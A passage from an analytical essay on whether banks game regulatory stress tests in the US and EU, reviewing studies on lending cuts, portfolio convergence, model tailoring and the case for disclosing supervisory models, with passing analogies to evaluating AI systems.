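The banks with poor results did not lend more to the borrowers that the test favored. In the two-pool example, the second pool would shrink and the first would stay the same size. This looks more like reducing risk than swapping one loan for another equally risky one. Many of the loans they cut were also of types that do default more often in recessions, such as those rated below investment grade. Bräuning and Fillat call the reduction a desirable policy outcome, but companies that relied heavily on low-scoring banks could replace only part of the lost credit, and their investment grew more slowly.

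The cuts by industry are harder to judge, because they made the banks safer only to the extent that the model is right about which industries lose more in a recession. The projected losses cannot show whether the model is right, because they come from the same model.

The theory in the 2020 paper has the same limitation. In simplified form, a bank there chooses its portfolio to minimize:

E[(target capital − actual capital)²] + *c* × E[(target capital − capital under the test)²]

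E is the average over possible outcomes, and *c* is how much the bank cares about the test. The larger *c* is, the more the bank avoids assets that do badly in the test and assets whose treatment it cannot predict. The formula has no term for the test's accuracy. A recession scenario differs from average conditions even if the model is perfect, so accurate and mistaken tests would both push banks away from the assets they penalize.

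Other studies of lending leave a similar doubt. Acharya, Berger and Roman found in 2018 that tested banks reduced credit to relatively risky borrowers, and Cortés and colleagues found in 2020 that the tests affected lending to small businesses. Supervisors would hope to see banks lend somewhat less to risky borrowers, but a bank gaming the model might make the same cuts.

More detailed loan records could help distinguish a bank gaming the test from one retreating from risk. Any model assigns the same projected loss rate to many loans that differ in risk. Among those loans, only the bank gaming the test would favor the riskier ones, which pay more interest. Researchers could compare the interest rates on new loans within each of the model's categories, and later compare the defaults.

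Researchers could also study how banks responded when the Federal Reserve revised its models. In 2013 it substantially changed its models for commercial property and credit cards, which covered about 22% of loan balances and 40% of projected losses. The revision did not make borrowers riskier, so a sudden change in lending afterward would show banks reacting to the model. Researchers would then need data on actual losses to tell whether the new loss rates had pushed banks in the right direction.

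*United They Fall* (Gandhi and Purnanandam, 2021) came closer to testing for gaming. A bank that only wants to look safe has no reason to avoid risks outside the test, and might take more of them to make up for lost income. Gandhi and Purnanandam combined 12 economic series from the scenarios into one index that captured about 80% of their movement. They then built a portfolio of shares whose returns were uncorrelated with the index and measured how closely each bank's share price followed it. After 2013, when formal annual testing began, tested banks became more exposed to this portfolio than untested banks did.

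A general retreat from risk would not explain that result, so it is the best evidence here that banks moved toward risks the test missed. But the index is a crude stand-in for the test. Half of its 12 series are interest rates, and none is a house-price or share-price index, though the scenarios include both. The portfolio could therefore contain risks that the test does cover. Investors' views of a bank also change for reasons largely unrelated to its choice of loans.

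### When many banks rely on one model

The two-pool example assumed that each pool would lose 6% in a crisis. Suppose instead that 6% is an average over two possible crises. In one, the first pool loses 10% and the second 2%, and in the other the rates are reversed. With $50bn in each pool, the bank loses $6bn either way. After the move to $70bn and $30bn, it loses $7.6bn in the first crisis and $4.4bn in the second. A bank with enough capital to absorb $7bn could have survived either crisis before the move, but now fails in the first. If ten such banks have made the same move, all ten fail together, even though each had a projected loss of only $5.2bn.

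Gutierrez Gallardo and colleagues warned that banks managing their capital to the Federal Reserve's projections all inherit the weaknesses of its models. Supervisors' models can be wrong. Before the financial crisis, the regulator of the US mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac ran a stress test that failed to detect their insolvency. Its house price scenario was milder than the real crash, and its model predicted too few defaults. *Optimal Stress Tests and Diversification* (Dogra and Rhee, 2017) cites this case as a reason to study how banks behave when a supervisor's information is imperfect.

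In their theory, some banks choose between two sound projects that pay off in opposite states of the economy. Other banks are bad, and their projects never pay off. The supervisor can recognize one sound project but can't tell the other from a bad bank's project.

An investor choosing at random among 100 sound banks and 30 bad ones has a 23% chance of picking a bad one. If 30 of the sound banks have chosen the second project, the supervisor's published results identify only the other 70 as sound. The chance of picking a bad bank then falls to zero among those 70 and rises to 50% among the remaining 60. If investors refuse to fund those 60, 30 sound banks lose funding because they hold assets that the supervisor's model cannot assess. Banks that foresee this will choose the first project, leaving the financial system with few investments that would pay off if the supervisor turned out to be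 wrong.

In this theory, even an honest bank with its own, possibly better, view of risk will give it up to avoid being mistaken for a bad one, without any bank exploiting an error. Investors will pay more for assets that do well when everything else does badly, which gives banks a reason to hold different portfolios. Dogra and Rhee find that this can outweigh the fear of being mistaken for a bad bank when bad banks are rare. The published version, *Stress tests and model monoculture* (Rhee and Dogra, 2024), keeps the main conclusion that publishing imperfect results pushes banks toward portfolios the regulator considers safe.

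### Growing more alike in the US, less alike in the EU

If the danger is real, tested banks should come to hold similar assets. Bräuning and Fillat compared how banks divided their assets among categories such as securities, corporate loans and retail loans. From 2011 to 2016 the portfolios of 19 tested US banks became about 6% more similar, while those of large untested banks barely changed. The quarter of banks with the worst results moved most toward the best performers, becoming 15% more similar to the top tenth, relative to other banks.

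Part of that last finding could have arisen without copying. Poor performers tended to have unusual portfolios, and a bank that starts far from the rest is likely to move closer over time. The regression controls for a bank's size and corporate lending but not for how unusual its portfolio was at the start.

The low scorers' corporate loan portfolios became more like those of the best performers in borrowers' credit ratings and industries, but not in their regions. The Federal Reserve had disclosed that it estimated a company's chance of default from its industry and the bank's internal rating of it. The clearest changes were therefore in the loan characteristics that the banks knew the model used, although any bank trying to reduce its risk would consider credit ratings.

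Each US bank's corporate lending became more diversified, yet the combined lending of all the tested banks became more concentrated. Suppose three banks of equal size each lend to a different industry, one of them retail, so each industry has a third of their combined loans. If every bank then shifts to 60% in retail and 20% in each of the other two industries, each bank is more diversified, but 60% of their combined loans are in retail. Bräuning and Fillat caution that a more concentrated system is not necessarily riskier, since banks may have converged on safer borrowers.

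Share prices also point to convergence. Gandhi and Purnanandam removed the movements of the overall market from bank share returns and found that the average correlation between two banks rose from at most 0.10 before 2009 to about 0.40 by the end of 2019. Tested banks' correlations rose by only 0.07 to 0.10 more than those of untested banks, so most of the rise must have causes other than the tests. After eight banks failed a test or passed only conditionally, their correlation with the other tested banks rose slightly, by about 0.04. This is weak evidence that banks changed their holdings in order to pass, because most failures in the early years concerned poor risk management or planning, not a lack of capital.

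In the EU, Barbieri and colleagues found the opposite. The portfolios of tested banks became about 1% less similar while the banks prepared for the 2021 and 2023 tests, and about 2% less similar during and after them. The banks that scored lowest diverged most. The three economists conclude that each bank reduced its risk in its own way, and that the tests therefore made the system safer.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different time spans. The US study follows banks through five years of annual tests, while the EU study looks at the quarters around two separate tests. Banks could become more alike over a decade and still diverge for a few months when each sells whatever it can most easily do without. The EU estimates also rest on a comparison with much smaller banks, and banks prepared for the 2021 test during the first year of the pandemic, which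 may have separately affected large banks' portfolios. For loans, the divergence was clear around the 2021 test, but the 2023 results were mixed. The choice of similarity measure is a less likely explanation, because Gandhi and Purnanandam used the same kind of measure as the EU study (the cosine of the angle between two banks' lists of portfolio shares) and still found that tested US banks converged.

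The design of the tests may also explain the disagreement. US banks all face the same models, while each EU bank uses its own, and EU results are less closely tied to required capital. If a single model causes banks to converge, the EU test should cause less convergence, which fits the evidence. This is still a conjecture, because there are only two systems and they differ in many other ways. Measuring US portfolios quarter by quarter around each test, and EU portfolios over a decade, would show how much of the disagreement comes from timing alone.

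## Tests in which the bank runs its own models

A European bank projects its own losses in a stress test, so it does not have to guess how a supervisor's model will treat its loans. The supervisor then has to work out whether the projections are honest, as a regulator would if AI developers ran their own evaluations. Economists have looked for gaming by comparing banks' projections in one test with their projections in the next, and they disagree about how much gaming they found.

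### From the scenario to the published result

The European Banking Authority (EBA) gives every bank the same methodology and two scenarios, a baseline that follows the expected path of the economy and an adverse one. Each bank starts from its balance sheet of the previous December 31, assumes it stays constant, and projects its losses, income and capital over three years under each scenario. It then submits the projections to its supervisor, usually the ECB.

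*The disciplining effect of supervisory scrutiny on banks' risk-taking* (Kok, Müller and Pancaro, 2019), an article for the ECB, describes how the ECB challenges a bank's projections in three cycles over several months. Supervisors check that the bank has followed the rules, then compare its projections with those of the ECB's own models and of similar banks. A large gap produces a "flag". After the first cycle, the bank must "comply or explain" by changing the projection or defending it with evidence. If the gap remains in the last cycle and the ECB finds the explanation too weak, the bank must accept the supervisor's view. The EBA therefore publishes figures that combine the bank's work with the supervisor's.

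Most of the bank's discretion lies in the models. Suppose a bank has €100bn of mortgages, and the adverse scenario keeps unemployment 5 percentage points higher for three years. If the bank estimates its model on data since 2008, each extra point of unemployment raises annual losses by 0.2% of the loans. If it also includes the calmer years before 2008, each point raises them by 0.15%. The first model adds €3bn to the projected losses and the second adds €2.25bn. A statistician could defend either choice, and the bank can see both results before choosing.

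Banks that use the internal ratings-based approach to capital requirements have more discretion than banks on the standardized approach. They use their own models to estimate how likely borrowers are to default and how much the bank would then lose, while banks on the standardized approach rely on outside credit ratings. The EBA limits banks' choices with floors, caps and prescribed methods. Even a summary of the main constraints fills a seven-page annex in the EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test* (2024), the methodology for that year's test.

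Banks have reasons to use this leeway even when a test has no pass mark. The EBA set a pass mark in 2014 but none in 2016, though supervisors still used the 2016 results in setting capital requirements. Quagliariello, who runs the EBA department responsible for stress testing, argues in *Are stress tests beauty contests?* (2020) that banks care more about outperforming one another than about finding their own risks. Investors do reward good results. *The certification role of the EU-wide stress testing exercises*, a study of the tests from 2014 to 2021, found that shares in banks that did well rose on average and became less volatile, while shares in banks that did badly fell and became more volatile.

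This kind of contest also weakens the ECB's comparison of banks with one another. If every bank understates its losses by a tenth to keep its place, each will still look normal next to the others, and the ECB could detect the problem only with its own models.

### How well the projections predicted losses

Banks do not publish their stress-test models, but the EBA publishes the loss rates that come out of them, by bank, country, year and scenario, for loans to companies and to households. Camara, Pessarossi and Philippon (2017), in *Back-testing European stress tests*, used these figures from the 2014 test to estimate what the models must have looked like. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

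log(loss rate ÷ (1 − loss rate)) = *α* + *β* × *F*

*F* summarizes how a country's economy does in a given year of a scenario, based on growth, inflation and unemployment. The bank's *α* sets its general level of losses, and its *β* sets how strongly its losses respond to the economy. At low loss rates, adding 0.1 to the right-hand side raises the loss rate by about 10%.

Camara and colleagues then replaced the scenario with what actually happened in 2014 and 2015 and compared the predicted losses with the provisions banks reported. The banks' baseline projections alone explained 29% of the variation in actual losses. Adding the equation's predictions raised this to 58%, so the stress projections contained information about each bank's exposures. The estimates also helped predict which bank shares would move most on economic news.

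They call the projections unbiased for the EU as a whole. The median bank supports this, with predicted losses of 0.49% of loans and actual losses of 0.52%. The averages are further apart, at 0.75% predicted and 1.15% actual, because the predictions missed very heavy losses at a few banks. In 2014, actual losses departed from the baseline by about 43% more than the equation predicted, though in 2015 the match was close.

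The study found no bias toward large or state-owned banks, and no sign that the scenarios favored countries with weak banking systems. But banks in those countries tended to project losses that were too low. Relative to the average bank, Italian banks' losses exceeded projections by 0.8% of their loans and Spanish banks' by 0.3%, while French and German banks' losses were about 0.3% lower than projected. Banks may have exploited lenient supervisors, or models built in good faith may have failed in weak economies.

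Growth in 2014 and 2015 was slightly better than the baseline, so this backtest could check the predictions only in mild conditions, whichever statistics were used. The predictions passed, but a bank that had understated only its losses in a deep recession would have been hard to catch. Camara and colleagues also left out 32 banks with restructuring plans, all of which had received state aid after 2008.

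### Holding the models constant

A bank that games its projections may still submit informative ones, so a good backtest does not rule gaming out. Niepmann and Stebunovs (2018), in *Modeling Your Stress Away*, looked for it more directly. These two Federal Reserve economists estimated much the same equation separately for the 2014 and 2016 tests, using 50 banks that took part in both, and then calculated what each set of models would have projected in the other test. (The *Journal of Banking & Finance* published a version of the paper in 2024; the figures here are from 2018.)

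Banks had little chance to change their loans in response to the 2016 scenario, because the EBA published it in February 2016 and the test used exposures from the previous December 31. Niepmann and Stebunovs pointed out in an earlier draft that banks could adjust their models instead.

The estimates for total credit losses under the adverse scenario were as follows:

| | 2014 scenario and loans | 2016 scenario and loans |
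|---|---|---|
| 2014 models | €254bn | €237bn |
| 2016 models | €387bn | €179bn |

Projected losses fell by €75bn between the two tests, from €254bn to €179bn. With the 2014 models, the new scenario and the change in banks' loans would have reduced them by only €17bn. The remaining €58bn, or 78% of the fall, came from the models. Put another way, losses in the 2016 test would have been 33% higher with the old models. (In *How EU banks modelled their stress away in the 2016 EBA stress tests*, their summary for a wider audience, Niepmann and Stebunovs give 28%, which matches the change in logarithms.)

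The 78% figure depends on which change is calculated first. If the models are changed first, the 2016 versions would have raised losses in the 2014 test from €254bn to €387bn, and the new scenario and loans would then have cut them by €209bn. In each test, the banks' models for that year gave lower losses than the other year's models would have. Niepmann and Stebunovs take this as a sign that banks tailored their models to each test.

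Part of this pattern could arise without tailoring, because the equation works with logarithms. If a true loss rate is 1% and the estimate is equally likely to be half or double that, the average estimate is 1.25%. Errors should be larger when the equation is applied to a scenario it was not fitted to, so they would inflate the €237bn and €387bn more than the other two figures, though nobody has measured by how much.

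Niepmann and Stebunovs put more weight on differences between banks. For each bank, they estimated how much the change in scenario would have raised losses under its 2014 model, and how much the bank's changes to that model lowered them. The banks facing the largest increases made the most favorable model changes. Each 1% increase from the scenario was associated with a reduction of about 1.4% from the model changes, after adjusting for changes in the riskiness of the bank's loans.

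### Which banks gained, and how investors reacted

On average, the model changes reduced a bank's projected losses by 2.8% of its CET1 capital, or 1.7% after removing the part that changes in risk could explain. For the ten banks with the largest reductions, the average was 15%. If the bank in the worked example reported in euros instead of dollars, with €60bn of CET1 capital and €500bn of risk-weighted assets, a 1.7% reduction would raise its lowest CET1 ratio by 0.2 percentage points before tax, and a 15% reduction would raise it by 1.8 points. The top-ten average is probably too high, because picking the banks with the largest estimated reductions also picks those whose estimates were too high by chance.

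The banks that gained most relied more on internal models. Their 2014 models had also understated actual losses by less than other banks' models had, which left them more room to lower their projections before looking unrealistic. Neither trait had a statistically clear effect of its own once the analysis also included the change in the scenario. Model changes also offset the scenario more strongly in countries that made up a larger share of a bank's lending, where an adjustment would affect the bank's total most.

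The results came out after markets closed for the weekend. Over the next two trading days, August 1 and 2, 2016, shares rose more at banks with more favorable model changes. A 10% reduction in projected losses from model changes was associated with an extra return of 0.2 percentage points. Niepmann and Stebunovs argue that investors expected lower capital requirements and higher dividends. They reason that a true fall in risk should, if anything, hurt shareholders, who profit from risk-taking while creditors bear part of the losses.

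The share prices are poor evidence for that reading. Camara and colleagues found that when economic news raised expected loan losses, bank shares fell by about 0.3% for each extra loss worth 1% of CET1. Shareholders evidently welcome lower losses, so a rise in the share price is consistent with either an honest improvement or a gamed one. The price of insurance against a bank's default should distinguish the two, since it would fall if the bank had become safer and rise if the bank merely expected to hold less capital. It rose at banks with favorable model changes, and rose less at those with plentiful capital, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

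### What survives the objections

An error in the 2014 equation can look like smoothing in the comparison between banks. For example, two banks might each project a loss of €1bn in 2014 and again in 2016. According to the 2014 equation, the new scenario should have raised the first bank's loss to €1.3bn and lowered the second's to €0.8bn. The method therefore attributes a €0.3bn reduction in the first bank's loss and a €0.2bn increase in the second's to model changes. Smoothing would produce this result, but the method would also produce it if the equation was wrong and the scenario made no difference to either bank.

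Niepmann and Stebunovs partly answer this with a second version, which measures the model changes on the 2014 scenario instead. Random errors in predicting the 2016 losses cannot create the pattern in this version, and the results were very similar. But an error that recurs in both years could still create the pattern, for instance if the equation leaves out something that drives losses.

In *Discussion Modelling Your Stress Away*, slides from the ECB's stress test modeling division, Kok tried many variations on the analysis. The table shows how much model changes offset the change in scenario, where −1 means they cancelled it completely.

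| Analysis | Estimate | Significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Niepmann and Stebunovs, 50 banks | −1.43 | Yes |
| Kok, 85 euro-area banks | −0.64 | Yes |
| First submissions, two loan types | −0.37 | No |
| First submissions, six loan types | −1.01 | Yes |
| First submissions, internal models only, two loan types | −1.59 | Yes |
| First submissions, internal models only, six loan types | −0.28 | No |
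| 2016 to 2018 tests, two loan types | −0.32 | No |
| 2016 to 2018 tests, six loan types | −0.72 | Yes |
| 85 banks, changes in *β* only | −0.47 | No |
| The same with other economic variables | −0.86 to +1.84 | Only +1.84 |

Published results include corrections that supervisors demanded, so an apparent model change could come from the ECB rather than the bank. First submissions predate those corrections. Kok concludes that the finding also holds in first submissions and is stronger there, as one would expect if the ECB later removed some of the gaming. The slides give less support to the claim that it is stronger, because the estimate for the two loan types used in the main replication is smaller in first submissions than in final results.

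The last two rows weaken the evidence of gaming the most. Kok reasoned that an honest bank's general level of losses can change between tests, but its sensitivity to the economy should not, so gaming should show up in *β*. The effect on *β* was weak. When house prices or bond yields replaced inflation in the equation, the estimate turned positive, which would mean that banks made their models harsher when the scenario became harsher.

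This test is narrower than the original, since a bank can also game its result by lowering *α*. But the finding changes sign depending on the choice of one variable, so it cannot support a precise estimate. Kok was sympathetic to the idea that banks behave strategically but doubted that the paper allowed strong conclusions.

Kok and the bank lobbyist Francisco Covas also object that the equation ignores where default rates start. A bank whose default rate has halved since the last test should project lower losses for the same recession. But this does not obviously explain the pattern, because the largest honest improvements would have to be at the banks whose test became harder. Countries that recovered between the tests tended to get milder scenarios, so banks there should have had both falling default rates and an easier test.

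The best-supported part of the finding is that projected losses changed less between tests than the earlier models implied. This holds in a larger sample and in some of the analyses of first submissions. The most likely reason is that banks did some tailoring, given their incentives and the freedom they had, and the ECB accepts in its own 2019 article that banks may behave this way. The size of the effect is much less certain, and neither the €58bn nor the 15% of CET1 for the top ten banks reliably measures what banks gained by gaming.

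Niepmann and Stebunovs also found that the 2016 models, taken together, predicted actual losses about as well as the 2014 models. If banks did tailor the models, the results still had some use for comparing one bank with another. That fits the backtest of the 2014 projections, and it means a supervisor could trust the rough ranking of banks more than each bank's projected loss of capital.

### What the supervisor's challenge achieves

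The 2011 test gives some idea of what happens when supervisors challenge banks less. National supervisors and the EBA led the checks that year, whereas the ECB led them in 2014. When Camara and colleagues repeated their backtest on 2011, the baseline turned out far too optimistic, and the stress projections added almost nothing to it. Central scrutiny is one plausible reason for the improvement in 2014, but other things had changed too. Governments had put better arrangements in place for rescuing a banking system, which made publishing bad news less dangerous, and the EBA released more detailed loss data than in 2011.

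Kok and colleagues counted the flags that the ECB raised on each bank's projected credit losses in the 2016 test, added up the capital at stake and recorded how many cycles the flags lasted. They used the flags to study whether scrutiny changed the banks' behavior afterward. They did not report how much the projections changed between the first and last submissions, which would most directly measure how much understatement the ECB's scrutiny removes.

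The study compared 63 tested banks with 69 smaller banks that the ECB did not test, using risk-weight density (risk-weighted assets for credit risk divided by exposures). Between 2015 and 2017, density fell by 4.2 percentage points more at the tested banks. On €100bn of exposures, that is €4.2bn less in risk-weighted assets. Among the tested banks, those with an above-median number of flags cut their density by a further 5.6 points, and those with flags still open in the third cycle by a further 2.5 points. A later version of the study, which Steven Ongena joined as an author, appeared in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation* in 2023.

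A bank can lower its risk-weight density by changing its internal models instead of its loans. Kok and colleagues checked for this using only exposures under the standardized approach, where the bank does not set the weights, and the density still fell. They also found no sign that the ECB had raised more flags on riskier banks. Both results make it more likely that scrutiny reduced actual risk.

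Other parts of the evidence are less clear. The amount of capital at stake in the flags made no difference, though a bank should respond more to a challenge that could cost it €2bn than to one over a trivial sum. Perhaps answering questions teaches a bank about its own loans whatever the sums involved, or perhaps the banks that received many flags were complicated ones that were going to simplify anyway. The comparison with small banks also has the same problem as the study of the 2021 and 2023 tests. In preliminary results on Kok's slides, the fall in risk-weighted exposures was smaller and no longer statistically significant when the comparison group consisted of banks that the ECB had tested in 2014 but not in 2016.

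The period that Kok and colleagues studied ended on December 31, 2017, the date of the balance sheets from which the next EU test started. Some of the fall in 2017 may therefore have been temporary preparation for that test, like the cuts before the 2021 and 2023 tests, rather than a lasting effect of the 2016 test.

Supervisors' challenges can also make banks more alike. A bank that receives a flag learns roughly what the supervisor expects, and the easiest response is to move its projection toward that benchmark, even if the benchmark is wrong. Kok's slides raise the possibility that banks' risk models, and then their portfolios, converge in this way and that banks take more risk as a result. The preliminary results pointed to less risk-taking, but the single supervisory model in the United States carries the same danger of convergence.

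### Projections that supervisors have taken over

European supervisors have responded partly by taking over some of the projections. According to PwC's *EBA publishes draft stress test methodology and templates for 2025*, they centralized the calculation of net interest income in the 2025 test. Net interest income is the difference between what a bank earns on loans and what it pays on deposits and other debt. A bank that calculated its own could improve its result by assuming that in a crisis it would raise loan rates quickly and deposit rates slowly.

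In a 2020 discussion paper, the EBA set out a more radical plan, the "two-leg approach", but did not adopt it. Supervisors and banks would each have produced their own results, and capital decisions would have been based on the supervisors' results.

The 2027 test will keep the same mixture. The EBA announced in June 2026 that banks would still make most projections, while supervisors would cover net interest income and net income from fees and commissions. For fees, the EBA's *2027 EU-wide stress test* (2026), the draft methodology, has an annex that sets out the method. Management Solutions' *EU-wide Stress Test 2027* (2026), a consultancy's summary of the draft, gives this division of work for the 63 banks in the test:

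| Projection | Who determines it in the 2027 draft |
|---|---|
| Net interest income | Calculated centrally, as in 2025 |
| Fee and commission income | Bank applies prescribed growth rates |
| Loan losses | Bank's models if it has permission, otherwise an ECB benchmark |
| Losses from misconduct, such as fines | Bank's estimates, subject to floors |
| Defaults of trading counterparties | Two to five of the most vulnerable among the bank's 40 largest |

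The draft also changes the rule on counterparty defaults. The 2025 rules assumed that three of a bank's ten largest counterparties would default. Under the new rule, a bank gains less by moving one risky counterparty from tenth place to eleventh, but it still estimates how vulnerable each counterparty is.

Misconduct losses show why floors are useful. The EBA's *2025 EU-wide stress test results* compares the baseline projections from the 2023 test with banks' actual losses in 2023 and 2024, and finds that banks tended to underestimate misconduct losses beyond the first year. The EBA describes this as a difficulty in projecting them. Honest error is a reasonable explanation, because a bank gains less from an optimistic baseline than from an optimistic adverse scenario. The floor limits how far a bank can underestimate losses, whether or not it does so deliberately.

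Loan losses are the largest source of losses in the adverse scenario, and Niepmann and Stebunovs found signs of tailoring in them. Supervisors have mostly let banks model these losses themselves. A central model would stop the bank from choosing between the €3bn and the €2.25bn in the mortgage example, but it would also discard what the bank knows about its own borrowers, and every bank could learn the same model.

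## Whether the supervisor should disclose its models and scenarios

In October 2025 the Federal Reserve published the equations and coefficients of its stress test models, and in September 2026 it voted to make this kind of disclosure permanent. US banks no longer have to infer hidden loss rates from past results. Whether disclosure makes gaming worse depends on how banks behave when the models are secret. Economic theory describes that behavior fairly precisely, but its assumptions only partly fit the US test.

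### How a secret model deters a bank

*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2020) presents a theory in which a bank chooses between a safe asset and a risky one. The bank knows what the risky asset would be worth in a crisis. The regulator has only an estimate from a model, which tends to be higher when the true value is higher but can be wrong. These details follow the 2020 draft; the *Journal of Finance* published the paper in 2023.

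The bank and the regulator also want different things. Suppose the safe asset always pays $1, while the risky one pays $2 in normal times and 50 cents in a crisis, which has a 10% chance. The risky asset pays $1.85 on average, so the bank prefers it. But if a bank short of cash in a crisis does $10 of damage to the rest of the economy, the expected damage is $1, and society would be 15 cents better off with the safe asset. In the theory, the bank always wants the risky asset, while the regulator wants the bank to hold it only if it would be worth enough in a crisis.

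A bank that buys the risky asset passes the test if the model's estimate is above a threshold. If it fails, it has to replace the asset with the safe one and bears a cost, such as a fall in its share price. When the regulator reveals the estimate in advance, the bank buys any risky asset that is going to pass, even one it knows to be bad. When the estimate is secret, the bank has to consider the chance of failing, and it buys only if

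*P* × *u* ≥ (1 − *P*) × *c*, which is the same as *P* ≥ *c* ÷ (*u* + *c*)

*P* is the chance that an asset of that true quality passes, *u* is the bank's gain from holding it, and *c* is the cost of failing. (In the paper's notation, *P* is 1 − *F*(*s*ₚ | *ω*), the probability that the estimate *s* exceeds the threshold *s*ₚ when the true crisis value is *ω*.)

If the regulator keeps its stress test model secret, a bank that knows an asset is bad will often avoid it, because bad assets are less likely to pass. Secrecy therefore makes the bank act on knowledge that the regulator doesn't have. But it can also deter the bank from holding an asset that would benefit society, if the risk that the model will underestimate the asset is too high.

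### A numerical case

Suppose three banks can each buy one risky asset. One asset is bad, one is fair and one is good, and the regulator can set a hard test or an easier one.

| Asset | Value to society if held | Chance of passing the hard test | Chance of passing the easier test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | −$10m | 20% | 40% |
| Fair | +$6m | 45% | 65% |
| Good | +$10m | 75% | 90% |

Failing costs a bank $8m. The next table gives the expected value to society of all three banks' choices, first for cautious banks, which gain $8m from a risky asset that passes, and then for eager banks, which gain $20m.

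| Policy | Cautious banks | Eager banks |
|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure, hard test | $8.2m | $8.2m |
| Full disclosure, easier test | $8.9m | $8.9m |
| Secrecy, hard test | $7.5m | $10.2m |
| Secrecy, easier test | $12.9m | $8.9m |
| Partial disclosure, easier test | $9.7m | $10.9m |

A cautious bank buys only if it has at least a 50% chance of passing. Under secrecy, the hard test deters the bank with the fair asset as well as the one with the bad asset, and society does slightly worse than under disclosure. With the easier test, the bank with the fair asset buys and the one with the bad asset still does not. Leitner and Williams prove that a regulator who can set the threshold freely always does better with full secrecy than with full disclosure, because an easier test can correct the excessive caution that secrecy causes. But the test can be too easy. If every asset passed, all three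 banks would buy and the total would be $6m.

Eager banks need only a 29% chance of passing, so the easier test no longer deters a bank whose asset is bad. The hard test does, but it rejects too many fair and good assets. Partial disclosure helps in this case. The regulator keeps the easier test and tells each bank in advance only whether the model's estimate is high enough to pass the hard test too. A bank that hears "yes" buys even if its asset is bad, while one that hears "no" becomes more pessimistic about passing. Out of 100 bad assets, 20 would get a "yes" and 20 of the other 80 would pass the easier test, so the chance after a "no" is 25% and the bank doesn't buy. For a fair asset, the chance after a "no" is 36%, so an eager bank still buys.

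### When banks differ

The result in favor of secrecy assumes that the regulator can tailor the threshold to each bank. Suppose it must instead give the same test to three timid banks, which gain only $0.4m from an asset that passes, and three reckless ones, which gain $50m. Each group has the same three assets as before. Timid banks need a 95% chance of passing before they will buy, so under secrecy they buy nothing with either test. Reckless banks need only a 14% chance, so they buy everything. The best the regulator can do under secrecy is to pass every asset, which produces $12m. Disclosure with the easier test produces $17.8m, because the timid banks can safely buy the assets they know will pass. Leitner and Williams find that full disclosure is better than secrecy whenever banks under a common threshold differ enough.

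This exception matters for the United States, where the Federal Reserve applies the same models and formula to 32 banks with very different businesses. Since 2020, a worse result has meant a larger capital buffer for a US bank, not a failing grade, so an unlucky estimate harms the bank less than it does in the theory. That weakens both the deterrent and the excessive caution that secrecy creates. The theory explains well why disclosure encourages gaming, but it can't show that secrecy would be better for the US test.

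The evidence that secrecy reduces useful investment is also indirect. Leitner and Williams cite a 2016 study by Gissler, Oldfather and Ruffino, which suggests that banks cut mortgage lending when they were unsure how regulators would define a "qualified" mortgage. That rule was still being written, and banks may react less to uncertainty about a supervisor's model whose results they see every year.

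### Announcing what will be checked

In a related 2006 study, the economist Edward Lazear asked whether someone who can check only a few of the things others do should announce the checks in advance. According to Leitner and Williams, he found that announcing them can help if people don't respond much to penalties.

A simple case shows why. A supervisor has enough staff to examine two of a bank's ten loan portfolios. The bank gains $3m for each portfolio on which it understates losses, and each time the supervisor catches it, it pays $10m. If the supervisor keeps the choice secret, the expected penalty per portfolio is 2/10 of $10m, or $2m, and the bank understates losses on all ten. Announcing the choice at least makes it honest about two. With a penalty of $20m the expected penalty rises to $4m, and secrecy keeps all ten honest. If *k* of *n* portfolios get checked, *b* is the gain and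 *f* the penalty, announcing is better when

(*k* ÷ *n*) × *f* < *b* < *f*

The US test covers all of a bank's main portfolios, but under only one of many possible recessions. Announcing the recession would get banks to prepare for that one, which is worthwhile if they would otherwise prepare for none. Most banks whose results determine their capital would prepare anyway. Bräuning and Fillat found that low-scoring banks cut the loans the test penalized even while the models were secret. Secrecy therefore looks better for these banks under Lazear's condition, and similar reasoning supports held-out tests of AI models. The choice makes little difference for a bank at the 2.5% floor, because a better result would not reduce the capital it must hold.

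### The case for disclosure

One argument for disclosure would hold even if disclosure didn't improve the test. The result sets a binding capital requirement, and US agencies ordinarily have to publish binding rules in draft and respond to comments. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said the test had always had limited transparency, unreasonable volatility and no meaningful appeals process. The journal's publisher, the American Bankers Association, was suing the Federal Reserve at the time. Morgan Stanley's successful appeal in 2025 shows that banks did have some recourse, but a bank that can't see the models' equations has to guess where the error is.

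Outside criticism might also make the models more accurate. The Federal Reserve's staff told its Board to expect useful comments from academics and financial analysts as well as banks (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*). Barr expects banks' comments to be as one-sided as their appeals, and so to gradually weaken the test. Academics don't have this bias, but they have less reason than banks to spend weeks on a model of credit-card losses.

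The first round of comments gives a little evidence on this. The final 2026 scenario was nearly the same as the draft. House prices fell 30% instead of 29%, commercial property prices fell 39% instead of 40%, and the increase in unemployment did not change. *Fed's Bowman previews new twists in stress test reforms* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Bowman said two new provisions of the final framework came from public comments. One of them may be the second market shock discussed below, since the staff's summary of the proposal doesn't mention it. If so, at least one comment made the test harder. But one year is too short to detect a gradual weakening.

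Banks also want predictable requirements so that they can plan. A bank unsure of its next result holds capital above its requirement as a precaution. If the bank from the worked example, with risk-weighted assets of $500bn, cuts this cushion from 2% to 1.5% of those assets, it frees $2.5bn for lending or for payouts to shareholders. Aiken and colleagues count better capital planning as a benefit that could increase the supply of credit. Much of that benefit would come from smaller cushions, which Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, counts as a drawback because they leave the bank weaker when losses arrive.

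The banking lawyer Randall Guynn argues that much of what critics call gaming is compliance, since published rules are meant to change how banks arrange their business. When a disclosed model correctly assigns high losses to a type of loan and banks respond by making fewer such loans, the test has worked. Guynn is right about these cases, and disclosure should produce more of them.

But a bank can comply with a rule and game it at the same time. In the earlier example of two loan pools, the bank moved $20bn into the loans whose losses the model underestimated. It broke no rule, and it needed $0.8bn less capital even though its risk had not fallen. How much of banks' response to disclosure is harmless compliance depends on how accurately the models estimate losses on the holdings that banks change. Deliberately simple models will get some of these losses wrong.

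### The earlier reason for secrecy

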